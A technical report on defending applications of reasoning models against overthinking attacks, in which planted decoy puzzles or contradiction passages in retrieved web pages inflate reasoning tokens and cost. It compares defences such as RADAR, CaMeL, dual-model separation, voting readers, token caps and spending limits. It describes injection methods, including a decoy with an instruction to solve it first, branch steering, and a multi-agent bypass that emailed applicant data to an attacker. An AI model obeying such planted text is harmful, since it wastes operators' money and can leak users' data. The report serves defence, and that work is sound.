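When RADAR detects a harmful state, it adjusts the attention weights towards the pattern seen in normal runs instead of stopping the model. This modestly reduced the average loop rate in attacked runs across the five models, from 37.0% to 27.2%. Average accuracy on normal questions rose from 67.5% to 71.5%, and only one model lost accuracy, by 0.8 points.

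An appendix compares RADAR with two other methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. AUSteer adjusts selected internal activations, and trigram blocking prevents any three-token sequence from appearing twice.

| Defence | Loop rate | Accuracy on normal questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 66.4% |
| RADAR | 40.0% | 65.6% |
| AUSteer | 37.3% | 66.4% |
| Trigram blocking | 0.0% | 58.4% |

AUSteer did slightly better than RADAR on both measures. Trigram blocking prevents exact loops, but it also prevents ordinary repetition, such as restating an equation, which probably explains the eight-point loss in accuracy. RADAR's main advantage is its early warning, which a host could use to end the reasoning and force an answer, as with a hard cap. The paper does not report how well this would work.

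### Would RADAR recognise a decoy?

The paper cites decoy tasks and contradiction passages as attacks but doesn't test RADAR on either, in the main experiments or the appendices. Any conclusion about them is therefore inferred from the definitions and the most similar test cases.

The definitions suggest that RADAR could miss decoys. A model that works through a Markov decision process makes real progress on the wrong problem, and the paper's labelling rules class a steadily advancing derivation as direct answering, however long it is. Solving a Sudoku involves more backtracking, but each correction is also progress, so a short solution could count as effective reflection. A long one could have far more than five corrections, and the rules send a case to a reviewer when the number of corrections and the progress point to different labels. The classifier uses only attention and length, and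 a decoy might change the attention in a way that the definitions don't predict.

Zhang and colleagues also note in their survey of resource consumption threats that overthinking can look like an extreme form of normal reasoning, which makes its causes hard to isolate.

Contradiction passages are a more promising case, because the model keeps returning to a conflict it can't resolve. In a similar test on GLM-4.7-Flash, the prompt asked why a bag of sweets weighs 1,937 grams when the correct total is 2,600. The model found the correct total early, then kept inventing explanations for the difference before it stopped normally after 2,583 tokens. RADAR classed every run of this attack on GLM as excessive reflection, with average confidence of 86%, even though none became a loop. But the classifier had trained on the same kind of attack, so this is only weak evidence that it would recognise a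 new one.

The correction may help less than the detection. Missing-premise problems resemble contradiction passages in that the model can't resolve them from the information it has. RADAR reduced the loop rate on those problems only from 60.8% to 52.8%, compared with 34.4% to 12.8% for LoopLLM. Loop rate is also the wrong measure for contradiction passages, because the model usually finishes normally after generating thousands of extra tokens.

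RADAR's schedule is also a problem for applications that retrieve long documents, because it checks the model when the combined length of the prompt and output reaches a power of two. A poisoned FreshQA request to o1 has about 7,600 input tokens, so the first check would come at 8,192 tokens, after about 590 reasoning tokens. The next would come at 16,384, after about 8,800 reasoning tokens. An average attack on o1 ends after 7,146 reasoning tokens, so a model with the same token counts would be checked only once. A host can fix this by checking every few hundred generated tokens.

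A host could test RADAR against these attacks by running its classifier on a hundred decoys, a hundred contradiction passages and a hundred difficult clean questions. The host would record the share of each group that the classifier flags, the number of tokens before each flag, and the total tokens after the correction. If the classifier flags difficult questions as often as decoys, the text monitor is the better choice, because it can compare the reasoning with what the user asked.

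## Keeping untrusted sources apart from the reasoning model

Monitoring can stop wasted reasoning only after it has begun. An operator can prevent most of the waste by keeping text that an attacker can write away from the model that reasons at length. A cheaper model reads the retrieved documents instead and passes on a result too restricted to contain a puzzle or a self-contradictory argument.

Researchers developed most designs of this kind to stop planted text from making an agent take a harmful action, such as sending an email or deleting a file. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the shared aim as ensuring that untrusted text cannot trigger a harmful action once a model has read it. An overthinking attack succeeds without any such action, as soon as a model reads the page and reasons about it, so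 a design can fully meet this aim and still leave the operator paying for all the extra reasoning.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list resource exhaustion among attackers' possible goals, but they do not measure it. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of any of these designs against decoy tasks or contradiction passages. The designs' effect on reasoning tokens is therefore inferred from how they work.

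### A reader model that fills in a form

Suppose a user asks whether a trade fair drew more visitors in 2025 than in 2024, and by how many. The application retrieves five documents, including a public wiki page where an attacker has planted a Markov decision process problem and an instruction to solve it first.

A reader model, a separate model that reads untrusted text and hands on only a restricted result, would handle the question in four steps:

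1. Before the application retrieves anything, the developer, or a model that sees only the user's question, chooses the fields. Here they are the number of visitors in 2024 and the number in 2025.
2. The reader receives one document and fills in the two fields, leaving a field empty if the document does not give the figure.
3. Ordinary code checks that each value is a whole number between 0 and, say, 1,000,000, and discards anything else.
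4. The reasoning model receives the user's question and the checked numbers, and writes the answer.

The decoy can't reach the reasoning model, because a whole number can't contain an instruction. A false visitor count can still get through. For a question this simple, code could do the subtraction instead, and the application would not need a reasoning model.

Like a relevance filter, the reader processes the decoy, so it should be a non-reasoning model with a short output limit. Many providers also offer structured output, which restricts the model's output to a given format. If a non-reasoning reader can output only two numbers, it can't write out the steps of solving a puzzle.

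Yes-or-no values, dates, numbers within a range and choices from a fixed list are the safest fields. Free text is much riskier, even when short. For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest limiting function names to 30 characters, which rules out most injected instructions. But 30 characters are enough to ask for the prime factors of a large number, so the code should also reject spaces and mathematical symbols.

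*ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of groups of AI agents, includes a looser version in which the reader returns a summary. The prompt tells the reader to ignore instructions and leave out anything that looks like one, but no code enforces this. A decoy may therefore survive in the summary, as context-agnostic decoys did when GPT-4o summarised FreshQA articles.

### The dual-model pattern

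The software developer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can use tools. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, runs both models and stores the quarantined model's results under names that the privileged model can refer to without seeing the results themselves.

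For the trade-fair question, the privileged model sends the orchestrator a search request for documents. It then prompts the quarantined model to find the two visitor counts, which the orchestrator stores as A and B. The privileged model writes a reply such as "The fair drew B visitors in 2025, compared with A in 2024", and the orchestrator inserts the numbers just before the user sees the reply.

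The privileged model's input is the same whether or not the wiki page contains a decoy, so the decoy can't lengthen its reasoning. The quarantined model is still open to attack. How it reasons hardly affects the risk of harmful actions, since it has no tools, but greatly affects cost.

Published tests often don't reflect this difference. When Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured task success in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, they tested models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, using the same model in both roles. In that setup, a planted puzzle could make the quarantined model reason as long as it would in an undefended application. An operator who copies the design to save tokens should put a non-reasoning model in the quarantined role.

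A small model may be good enough for that role. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the pattern to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. With a 7-billion-parameter model viewing the screen, the agent completed 65% of 60 tasks within five attempts, compared with 67% for a 32-billion-parameter model and 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks. Results depended much more on the model that made the plan.

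Hiding the values also prevents the privileged model from noticing mistakes, such as the quarantined model returning 480 visitors instead of 48,000. A reasoning model that sees the checked numbers might notice such a mistake, but then an attacker can influence its reasoning by planting conflicting numbers.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the dual-model pattern further. The privileged model writes a complete program before the application retrieves any text. For the trade-fair question, a simplified version might look like this:

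```
docs = search("trade fair visitors 2024 2025")
a = quarantined_model("visitors in 2024", docs, whole_number)
b = quarantined_model("visitors in 2025", docs, whole_number)
reply("Change from 2024 to 2025: ", b - a)
```

A special interpreter runs the program, records which source each value came from, and checks security rules before each tool call, for example to stop private data from going to an outside address. Planted text can change the values of `a` and `b`, but it can't add a line to the program.

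The user's question alone determines how long the privileged model reasons about this program, but the number of calls to the quarantined model depends on the program. If the program keeps searching until it finds a figure, a page that omits the figure can cause repeated calls. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes replacing CaMeL's version of Python with a stricter language that has bounded loops, to make programs easier to analyse. Bounded loops would also cap the number of calls.

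An attacker may also be able to choose between branches already in the program, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement sent the agent to another website. A question-answering program might send documents to an expensive reasoning model whenever two sources disagree, so a single false number would trigger that branch. A cost estimate should therefore assume that every request takes the most expensive path.

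The protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent never showed the database text to its own privileged model, but it copied a summary of it into a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. A decoy could reach a reasoning model the same way.

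Multi-CaMeL, an extended version of CaMeL, separates each request into a trusted message and a set of data values. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model never sees the values. Across five models, each tested with 949 attacks meant to cause harmful actions, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

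### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo is a set of office, banking and travel tasks for testing agents against injected instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* and report that it used nearly three times as many tokens on the median task. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compare CaMeL's task success with an undefended agent's. The table also covers AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, and OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary desktop software. Fides is a related design that calls the privileged model at every step, whereas CaMeL calls it once.

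| Design and test | Tokens, relative to no separation | Task success without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues (tokens) and Bhagwatkar and colleagues (task success) | 2.82× input, 2.73× output | 83% → 54% |
| CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, Peters-Gill and colleagues | – | 21.6 points lower on average |
| CaMeL on OSWorld, Foerster and colleagues | 1.88× in total | 42% at the first attempt, 65% within five |
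| Fides on OSWorld, Foerster and colleagues | 29.6× in total | 33% at the first attempt, 67% within five |

The 83% and 54% figures come from different sources, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results and used the published figure. On AssetOpsBench, the two strongest models lost 13.4 points, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

The OSWorld percentages cover 60 tasks that the agent had solved without separation, so 100% would mean no loss. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, the CaMeL version solved 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five. The paper's headline figure is 57%, but an application would reach it only by making up to five attempts and recognising which one succeeded.

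The 1.88× figure counts input and output together, so it may understate the effect on cost. Output on GPT-6.2 Astra costs five times as much as input, and the privileged model's plans averaged 213 lines of code, about four times as long as on AgentDojo.

Part of the task success is lost because the privileged model writes the program before it sees any data. It needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool description. CaMeL also works poorly when the next step depends on what a document contains, as when a user asks it to follow the instructions in an email.

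These costs are hard to justify by token savings alone. If the AgentDojo ratios held for FreshQA questions on Astra, a clean request would cost about 23 cents instead of 8.4. Because a decoy adds about 27 cents, CaMeL would break even only if more than half of all requests retrieved one. A cheaper quarantined model would lower that share, but the main reason to choose CaMeL is that the application can take harmful actions.

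Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested a model that cleans each tool's output and passes on free text. It kept task success at 74% on AgentDojo and stopped every attack in the standard set. However, they argue that the attacks in such benchmarks are too weak, and none of them was a decoy.

### Other design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, including the dual-model pattern and CaMeL's approach, which they call code-then-execute. The table applies all six to the trade-fair question.

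| Pattern | How it would handle the question | Where planted text could lengthen reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks a fixed action, such as linking to the fair's statistics page | Nowhere, since no model reads the page |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to one search and one reply, then reads the documents | In the main model |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document, and code or another model combines the results | In the separate readers, and in the final model if figures conflict |
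| Dual model | The privileged model writes the reply around hidden values | In the quarantined model |
| Code-then-execute | The privileged model writes a program that calls a quarantined model | In the quarantined model |
| Context minimisation | The model turns the question into a database query and drops the user's wording before replying | In the main model, if the results contain planted text |

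Plan-then-execute is the clearest example of a defense that protects against harmful actions but not against extra reasoning. The wiki page can't make the model send an email that wasn't in the plan, but the model still reads the page and may solve the whole decoy problem before it replies.

The action selector is the cheapest of the six and needs no reader. It suits applications where many questions have a standard answer, such as a customer-service chatbot that links to an order or a settings page.

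### Reading each document separately

In the map-reduce pattern, a poisoned document can affect only the model call that reads it. Several defences against planted wrong answers use the same idea. RobustRAG divides the retrieved passages into isolated groups, gets an answer from each and combines the answers by voting on keywords or next-word probabilities. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reports that this loses a lot of information, so RobustRAG does less well when no passages are poisoned and struggles with long answers.

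Shen and colleagues combine the answers differently. A model first answers the question from each document alone. A small classifier then compares every pair of answers (ten comparisons for five documents) and marks the pairs that contradict each other. The software keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not conflict, and breaks ties in favor of higher-ranked search results. The model then reads the full text of the remaining documents and answers the question again.

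If the classifier makes no mistakes, this method removes every malicious document as long as fewer than half are malicious. The proof assumes that a malicious document leads to a different answer from the honest ones. This assumption is reasonable for planted falsehoods, but an overthinking attack is designed to leave the answer unchanged.

In the trade-fair example, the poisoned wiki page would probably yield the correct figures. Because its answer would match the others, the page would stay in the set, and the final call would include the full decoy. If the same reasoning model handled both calls, it might solve the decoy twice, and the defence could almost double the extra reasoning the attack causes.

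*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes HODOR, a defense against an attack that splits a false claim between two harmless-looking documents. For example, one document might say that Argentina won a certain Olympic tournament, and the other that the winner of that tournament also won the 2018 World Cup. A model that reads both concludes that Argentina won the World Cup. HODOR gets an answer from each document separately and takes a majority vote, so no model sees both halves of the claim.

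The split attack succeeded 83% to 90% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 57% to 79% of the time with ReliabilityRAG's filter applied. HODOR lowered the attack's success rate on every dataset, but clearly reduced accuracy on HotpotQA, where a correct answer often depends on facts from several documents. The *InceptionRAG* experiments limited every answer to 100 tokens, so they provide no evidence about long reasoning.

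Voting would suit the trade-fair question if most of the documents gave both years' figures. If the wiki page's reader reached its limit while working on the decoy, the application would lose only one vote out of five. But if each document gave the figure for only one year, no reader could answer and the majority result would be "unknown". Readers that return facts instead of answers avoid this problem, because the final step can combine the 2024 figure from one document with the 2025 figure from another.

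Some questions need a second round of reading. To find the home city of the fair's organiser, the application must first identify the organiser and then search for that name. It can pass the name on as a checked field, but each round adds calls and gives an attacker another chance to plant a false value.

### The maximum cost

Separate reading gives a simple limit on output. Suppose an application reads k documents and limits each reader to b output tokens, including any reasoning. If reader i uses oᵢ tokens and the final step uses f, with a limit of B, then

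o₁ + o₂ + … + oₖ + f ≤ kb + B.

The limit holds whatever the documents contain. With five documents and limits of 300 tokens per reader and 2,000 for the final step, a request uses at most 5 × 300 + 2,000 = 3,500 output tokens.

A single joint call with a hard cap of 3,500 tokens has the same maximum token use as separate readers, but a decoy in one poisoned page can consume all of it and leave the user without an answer. With separate readers, the decoy can consume at most 300 tokens, and the final step still has the other four documents and its own 2,000 tokens.

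The table compares costs for five documents of 1,500 tokens each. For the joint call, it applies Astra's prices to the token counts that Zhang and colleagues measured on DeepSeek-V3.2 for clean HotpotQA questions and for contradiction passages. Each reader receives 200 tokens of instructions and normally writes 40 tokens, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The final step receives 300 tokens and, on clean text, produces as much reasoning as the joint call.

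| Arrangement | Output, clean | Output, poisoned | Cost, clean | Cost, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One joint call, no cap | 1,549 | 10,721 on average | 12.2 cents | 48.9 cents |
| One joint call, 3,500 cap | 1,549 | 3,500 at most | 12.2 cents | 20.0 cents |
| Five readers and a final step | 1,749 | 3,500 at most | 8.3 cents | 11.4 cents |

The separate readers save money even on clean traffic, because the expensive model no longer reads the documents. The figures for clean traffic exclude requests that reach a limit, and the calculation leaves out the cost of any wrong answers.

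The readers can run in parallel. At 100 tokens a second, a full set of readers takes three seconds and the final step takes at most 20, for a total of at most 23 seconds, compared with 35 for the capped joint call.

The limit holds only if the application fixes the number of calls in advance. If it retries each failed reader once, the maximum becomes 2kb + B. If it splits each document into c chunks, the maximum is ckb + B, and an attacker can raise it by lengthening a page unless the application also limits c. With r rounds of reading, the maximum is rkb + B.

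### What still gets through

An attacker can put false or conflicting values in the permitted fields. If the five readers return 48,200, 48,200, 51,000, 39,500 and 12,000 visitors for the same year, the final model may use its whole reasoning allowance trying to reconcile them. Code can resolve the conflict before the values reach the model, for example by taking the median. With five values, two false ones can't push the median outside the range of the other three. The application can also report the range to the user, since honest sources may count visitors differently.

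A contradiction passage is harder for voting to handle because the whole contradiction is in one document. Reading documents separately breaks up the two-document attack in *InceptionRAG*, but it doesn't split a contradiction passage. A reasoning reader might go back and forth between the conflicting figures until it reaches its limit. A non-reasoning reader that can return only one number has to pick a figure, which may be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't reach the reasoning model.

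Asking readers for a yes-or-no field on whether the document gives more than one figure is safer than asking for every figure and its definition. The full list could help with honest disagreements, but it would give the final model most of the contradiction again. With the yes-or-no field, the application can leave out documents that give more than one figure or link to them in the answer.

Other tasks need the full text. The quarantined model can summarize a web page and send the summary directly to the user, without involving the reasoning model. But judging which of three reports makes the best argument requires a model that both reads the reports and reasons about them. So do murder mysteries like those in MuSR, because nobody can list the useful clues before reading the story.

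This separation limits coding agents even more. In the strictest design from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a quarantined model turns outside code and documentation into a formal list of functions, and the agent receives only that list. It can call the functions but can't read explanations or examples, or fix a fault inside the code. Skill files don't work with this design because the agent has to read and follow them.

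### Sorting sources by trust

An operator can send sources that strangers can't edit straight to the reasoning model and separate only the rest. This limits the loss of accuracy to the requests that need protection.

| Who can change the text | Examples | Route |
|---|---|---|
| A few trusted staff | Published policies, reviewed manuals, product databases | The reasoning model reads the full text |
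| People the operator can identify | Company wiki, documents from partners | Readers with fixed fields, or full text after a review |
| Anyone | Web pages, forum posts, incoming email, public code | Readers with fixed fields, or a non-reasoning model that replies directly to the user |

The operator should assign these classes by who can edit a source, not by how reliable its text looks. For example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a furniture shop's internal documents a low risk for its chatbot, partly because the company could probably identify an employee who planted malicious text. That judgement assumes the collection excludes product reviews, which customers write.

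One source may also contain different classes of text. An application needs the free and busy times in a shared calendar to make a booking, but other people can write anything in an event's description. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest hiding the descriptions from the booking agent. An online shop could similarly send its own product data to the reasoning model and customers' reviews to readers.

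Shen and colleagues argue that attackers find it harder to reach the top search results, because search companies have fought manipulation for more than two decades. That is a good reason to prefer higher-ranked pages when sources disagree, but not to trust them fully, since anyone can edit some high-ranking pages, such as those on Wikipedia.

When a request needs both trusted and untrusted sources, the reasoning model can read the trusted documents in full and receive only checked fields from the untrusted ones. Often the trusted documents are enough, so the application can try them first and search more widely only if they do not contain the answer. Outsiders can't influence that decision, because they can't edit the trusted documents.

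Sorting requests so that only some go through a strict design can greatly reduce the average loss in task success. If CaMeL lowers task success by 21.6 points and the application uses it for one request in five, the average loss is about 4.3 points, provided those requests are no harder than the rest.

Text should keep the class of its source when it is copied or reused. If an employee pastes part of a web page into a reviewed manual, or the application stores an answer based on a forum post, that text is still untrusted until someone checks it. CaMeL's interpreter tracks the origin of each value, and multi-CaMeL preserves this record when one agent passes data to another. In a simpler application, the operator can store each document's class and a fingerprint of the reviewed version. If the fingerprint no longer matches, the document goes to a reader until someone reviews it again.

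## Combining the defences in a working system

Most applications need both a hard cap, which limits what an attack costs, and some screening or separation of sources, which can save the answer. A sensible order of work starts with the steps that cost least and hold against the most attacks:

1. Log the tokens, finish status and retrieved documents of every request for a week or two.
2. Use those logs to set a hard cap on each call, and choose one fallback for calls that reach it.
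3. Add spending limits for each job, user and day.
4. Measure how often the application retrieves text that outsiders can edit, then screen or separate those sources if the risk justifies the cost.

An application that can send email, delete files or spend money is an exception. It needs its untrusted sources separated before launch, because a harmful action can do far more damage than wasted tokens.

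### Why the cap comes before screening

A token cap works without detecting the planted text, which a screen must do. In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang and colleagues made models' output up to 26.1 times as long on a set of mathematics problems by mixing up the premises and questions, with no decoy task. They gave the models these problems directly, but a similar muddle in a retrieved document could get past a screen that looks for stray puzzles. A 2,000-token cap would stop the model at the same point whether the document contained a muddled problem or a Sudoku.

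Gu and colleagues likewise recommend limiting the work a system does instead of trying to detect every attack. They distinguish limits on the work that enters a compute-heavy stage from limits on the results that leave it. For example, shortening the displayed answer to 200 words does not reduce the thousands of hidden tokens generated before it.

Once the cap is in place, screening saves little money. On FreshQA, a 2,000-token cap leaves at most about 1,435 extra reasoning tokens per poisoned request, or 5.7 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra. The main reason to screen is then to save the answer. If p is the share of requests that retrieve poisoned text, d the share of attacks the screen stops, e the extra cost that remains under the cap and v the cost of a lost answer, screening pays for itself when its net cost per request is below

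d × p × (e + v).

The limit is 0.95 cents per request when d is 90%, p is 1% and v is one dollar. It falls to 0.05 cents if lost answers cost nothing. The formula assumes that every poisoned request loses its answer at the cap, so a good fallback lowers v. The formula also leaves out the answers that the screen spoils.

### OWASP's guidance and the lack of known incidents

In August 2026, OWASP (2026), an open-source security community, published a new edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*. Unbounded consumption, which covers attacks that run up an application's costs, rose from tenth place to sixth. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry now focuses on the gap between what a request costs the attacker and what it costs the victim, and lists reasoning models as one cause. It says that limiting the number of requests is no longer enough, and recommends controls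 that count tokens, spending caps, and circuit breakers that stop an agent. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) adds that these breakers should limit loops and recursion depth, meaning how many times a task can start further tasks.

This advice matches the second and third steps above. It came from a ranking that gave three-quarters of the weight to practitioners' votes and the rest to 7,714 recorded incidents, so the new position partly reflects judgement about risk rather than a count of attacks.

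No public report appears to document an attacker using planted text to inflate the reasoning of a live application. The nearest real case, described in Zhang and colleagues' survey of resource consumption threats, had no attacker. Heavy traffic at DeepSeek-R1's launch, together with an underestimate of the computation its reasoning would need, exhausted the available capacity and disrupted the service. The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none has happened, because the answers look normal and few operators would trace a larger bill to a document. It is still a reason to start with the inexpensive defences and require measurements before paying for the expensive ones.

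### Limits for users, sessions and sources

Prompt Security's *Denial of Wallet in AI* points out that ten cheap requests should not count the same as ten that each start a long agent workflow. It recommends limits on tokens, simultaneous requests and spending for each user and each customer organisation. These limits work well against someone who types in expensive prompts, but against planted text they can penalise honest users, as PD³F's reputation scores would. A user who reaches the limit should therefore get the cheaper fallback model instead of a refusal, and the operator should restore any tokens later traced to a poisoned source.

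A session limit covers one conversation or one agent job, however many calls it makes.

A source limit applies to a document or website. For every request that retrieves the source, the application adds the reasoning tokens used to a running total and subtracts the normal average. Suppose the total starts at zero each day, and the application stops giving the source to the reasoning model when the total reaches 20,000. With the FreshQA average of 565 tokens and a cap of 2,000 per request, a poisoned page that pushes every request to the cap would reach the limit after 14 requests and add about 80 cents of reasoning on Astra. For a clean page, requests above and below the average mostly cancel out. After 100 requests, the total would typically be within about 5,600 tokens of zero, which is the standard deviation of 558 multiplied by the square root of 100. The total for a page that attracts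 hard questions will drift upwards, so the application should subtract the average for that kind of question.

A daily spending limit for the whole application is a check on the other defences. With 10,000 FreshQA-like requests a day, normal spending is about $840. If every request reached the cap and went to a non-reasoning model, the total would be about $1,610. Spending above $1,700 would therefore point to unexpected traffic, longer documents or a fault such as repeated retries. At that point the application should switch to the cheaper model rather than shut down, because a shutdown would let an attacker take the whole service offline.

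### Keeping long requests from delaying others

As Kumar and colleagues note, unusually long generations can make other users wait. Suppose an operator's server can handle ten requests at once, each at 100 tokens a second, and one request arrives every second. The average number of busy places is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each request takes. Clean FreshQA requests take about 6.4 seconds, so they keep about six places busy. Poisoned ones take 72 seconds. If 10% of requests are poisoned, the server needs

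0.9 × 6.4 + 0.1 × 72 = 13 places.

The system has ten places, fewer than it needs during the attack, so the queue grows as long as the attack continues and delays even users whose documents are clean. A 2,000-token cap shortens poisoned requests to about 21 seconds and lowers the requirement to 7.8 places.

Separate queues protect ordinary users further. Every request starts in the normal queue, and the server moves it to a slow queue if it passes 1,000 reasoning tokens. If the server in this example has seven places for normal requests and three for slow ones, about 5.9 of the normal places and 1.7 of the slow places would be busy on average, based on the FreshQA baseline. If the attack grows, the slow queue fills first. About 13% of clean requests also pass 1,000 tokens, so some users with hard questions would wait behind the poisoned requests.

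Customers of a hosted model can't control its queues, but they can limit how many agent jobs run at once so that those jobs don't use up the account's allowance and block short questions. According to Gu and colleagues, whether a longer request causes an outage depends on the system's spare capacity, the time available, and how the system handles late results. The same amplification that does no harm to an overnight report can therefore make a live chat unusable.

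### When planted text adds calls

A cap on output tokens per call doesn't limit an agent's total usage, because the agent decides after each step whether to call the model or a tool again. If planted text leads it to make 30 model calls and each reaches a cap of 2,000 output tokens, the job uses 60,000 output tokens, which costs $2.40 on Astra.

In *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested agents for shopping, email and operating-system tasks. The planted text stayed in the agent's history and affected later steps as well as the one that retrieved it. The table shows the results of their main method on the shopping agent, once the agent had opened the attacker's page.

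| Model | Time per task | Growth in visible reasoning | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 → 170 seconds | 5.1× | 92% → 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30 → 325 seconds | 9.7× | 95% → 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 → 310 seconds | 9.1× | 96% → 96% |

Li and colleagues found that reasoning grew 3.3-fold to 11.2-fold across all their methods and agents. The attack first had to get the agent to open the page, which succeeded 58% of the time on the GPT-3.5 shopping agent. The planted text then took effect 82% of the time. Multiplying the two rates, they estimate an overall success rate of about 48%. These models are old, and newer agents may behave differently. But the paper's warning about caps does not depend on the model, because an attacker can respond to a limit on each step by spreading the work over more steps.

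Tools can add calls too. In one example from *OverServe* (2026), a tool that gave truthful status reports, together with a line added to the prompt, raised a job from 5 calls to 40. In another, the number rose from 5 to 42 and the job still passed all four checks. Both jobs stopped only at the agent's 40-turn limit. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes a malicious tool server that lengthens jobs in a similar way while the task still succeeds. Its highest result was a 658-fold increase in output tokens, according to Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) in *Persistent Billable State*. In all these attacks someone controls a tool, which requires more access than editing a web page, but the defence against extra calls is the same.

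More calls also raise the cost of input, because an agent usually sends its whole history each time. If the first prompt has P tokens and each call adds T, then N calls process

N × P + T × N × (N − 1) / 2

input tokens in total. With P at 5,000 and T at 2,500, ten calls process 162,500 tokens and thirty process about 1.24 million. Three times as many calls therefore use almost eight times as much input. Discounts on cached input soften this a good deal. If the provider caches everything except each call's new text, the input costs 27 cents for ten calls on Astra and $1.08 for thirty.

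### Limits that stop an agent job

Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested four limits that the application checks before each new model call: prompt size, prompt growth since the last call, number of tool calls and money spent so far. They replayed 41 recorded attacks in which tools returned padded text and requests for further calls. The limits stopped every attack at all three settings (strict, moderate and relaxed). The growth limit usually acted first, and at the moderate setting it wrongly stopped only 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs.

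The fixed limit on tool calls did much worse on legitimate jobs. At the moderate setting, it allowed five tool-using turns in a row and interrupted all 60 test jobs that needed 8 to 12 steps. A revised rule that also depended on how fast the history was growing interrupted none of them and still contained all 41 attacks. The ten-cent spending limit stopped 7 of the 60 jobs.

In another test, 13 of 24 jobs finished under a fixed limit of ten cents. When the limit could rise to as much as 16 cents after the software had verified some progress, 22 finished, though the larger budget alone might explain the difference. Each of the nine jobs that the fixed limit interrupted had already passed nine of its ten checkpoints, so the operator had paid for nearly all the work and received no finished result. An agent that reaches its limit should save its work and ask the user whether to continue.

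A spending limit also needs to stop a job before it goes over budget. The tested version stopped a job only after its spending had passed the threshold, so the last call could overshoot. Before each call, the application can instead try to reserve the call's maximum price from the remaining budget, and stop the job if too little is left.

Operators can't assume that their tools include such limits. Zhang, Xia and colleagues inspected the full code of 95 public projects that connect tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Only 17 had any of the four kinds of safeguard, and only one had a limit on cost. When the researchers reported the problem, the maintainers of the protocol's Python library replied that the application is responsible for limiting what goes back to the model.

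### Three applications and their costs

The table applies these measures to three imagined applications. It uses Astra's prices for the reasoning model, and $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for a non-reasoning helper. The last column assumes a decoy that adds 7,000 reasoning tokens, except for the coding agent, where planted text leads to 30 calls.

| Application | Normal cost | Worst case, defended | Under attack, undefended |
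|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant over reviewed company documents | 5.2 cents | 12.1 cents | 33 cents |
| Question answerer on the open web | 7.2 cents | 15.6 cents | 43 cents |
| Coding agent, per job | 43 cents | $1.20 | $3.48 with only a per-call cap |

When the assistant uses reviewed company documents, it gives the model 3,000 tokens of policies and manuals, and the model normally produces 600 reasoning tokens and a 100-token answer. The input costs 2.4 cents and the output 2.8. The operator limits output to 2,200 tokens, so the model costs at most 11.2 cents per call. Calls that reach the limit go to the helper, which costs another 0.9 cents.

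The main defence is to continue letting only a few trusted staff edit these documents. The application leaves out any document whose fingerprint no longer matches the reviewed version. A cheap model can also check each new version for tasks that don't belong there. Checking 10,000 documents of 3,000 tokens each once costs about $60.

The operator decides against running a relevance filter on every request. If the filter wrote out half of the retrieved text, it would cost 2.1 cents and save 1.2 cents on Astra's input, a net cost of 0.9 cents per request. If one request in a thousand retrieved poisoned text and each lost answer cost a dollar, even a perfect filter would be worth only about 0.1 cents per request by the formula above. Strict separation would cost even more and might make answers worse.

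The defences are most likely to fail when a reviewer approves a contradiction passage because it looks like a genuine disagreement between two reports, or when an employee pastes a poisoned web page into a manual. The model then reaches its reasoning cap, and the helper answers with less reasoning than the question may need.

To answer factual questions, the application retrieves five pages of 3,000 tokens each from the open web. The helper screens each page in a separate call and returns sentence numbers, which code turns into an extract. The extract is normally 200 tokens per page and never more than 400. Giving Astra the full pages instead would cost about 15 cents per clean request.

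The five calls cost 3.4 cents and the final Astra call costs 3.8, so the filter halves the cost of clean traffic and is worth using even when there are no attacks. In the worst case, the total is 14.8 cents, with the helper's calls reaching their 200-token output limits, the extracts reaching full length and Astra producing 2,200 output tokens. A fallback answer from the helper adds 0.8 cents. For questions about a date or a quantity, the helper can fill in a fixed field instead.

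The operator rejects three defences. It can't prepare pages in advance because they come from the live web. Off-the-shelf injection detectors missed every decoy in tests. CaMeL uses extra tokens, which are hard to justify for an application that only displays text.

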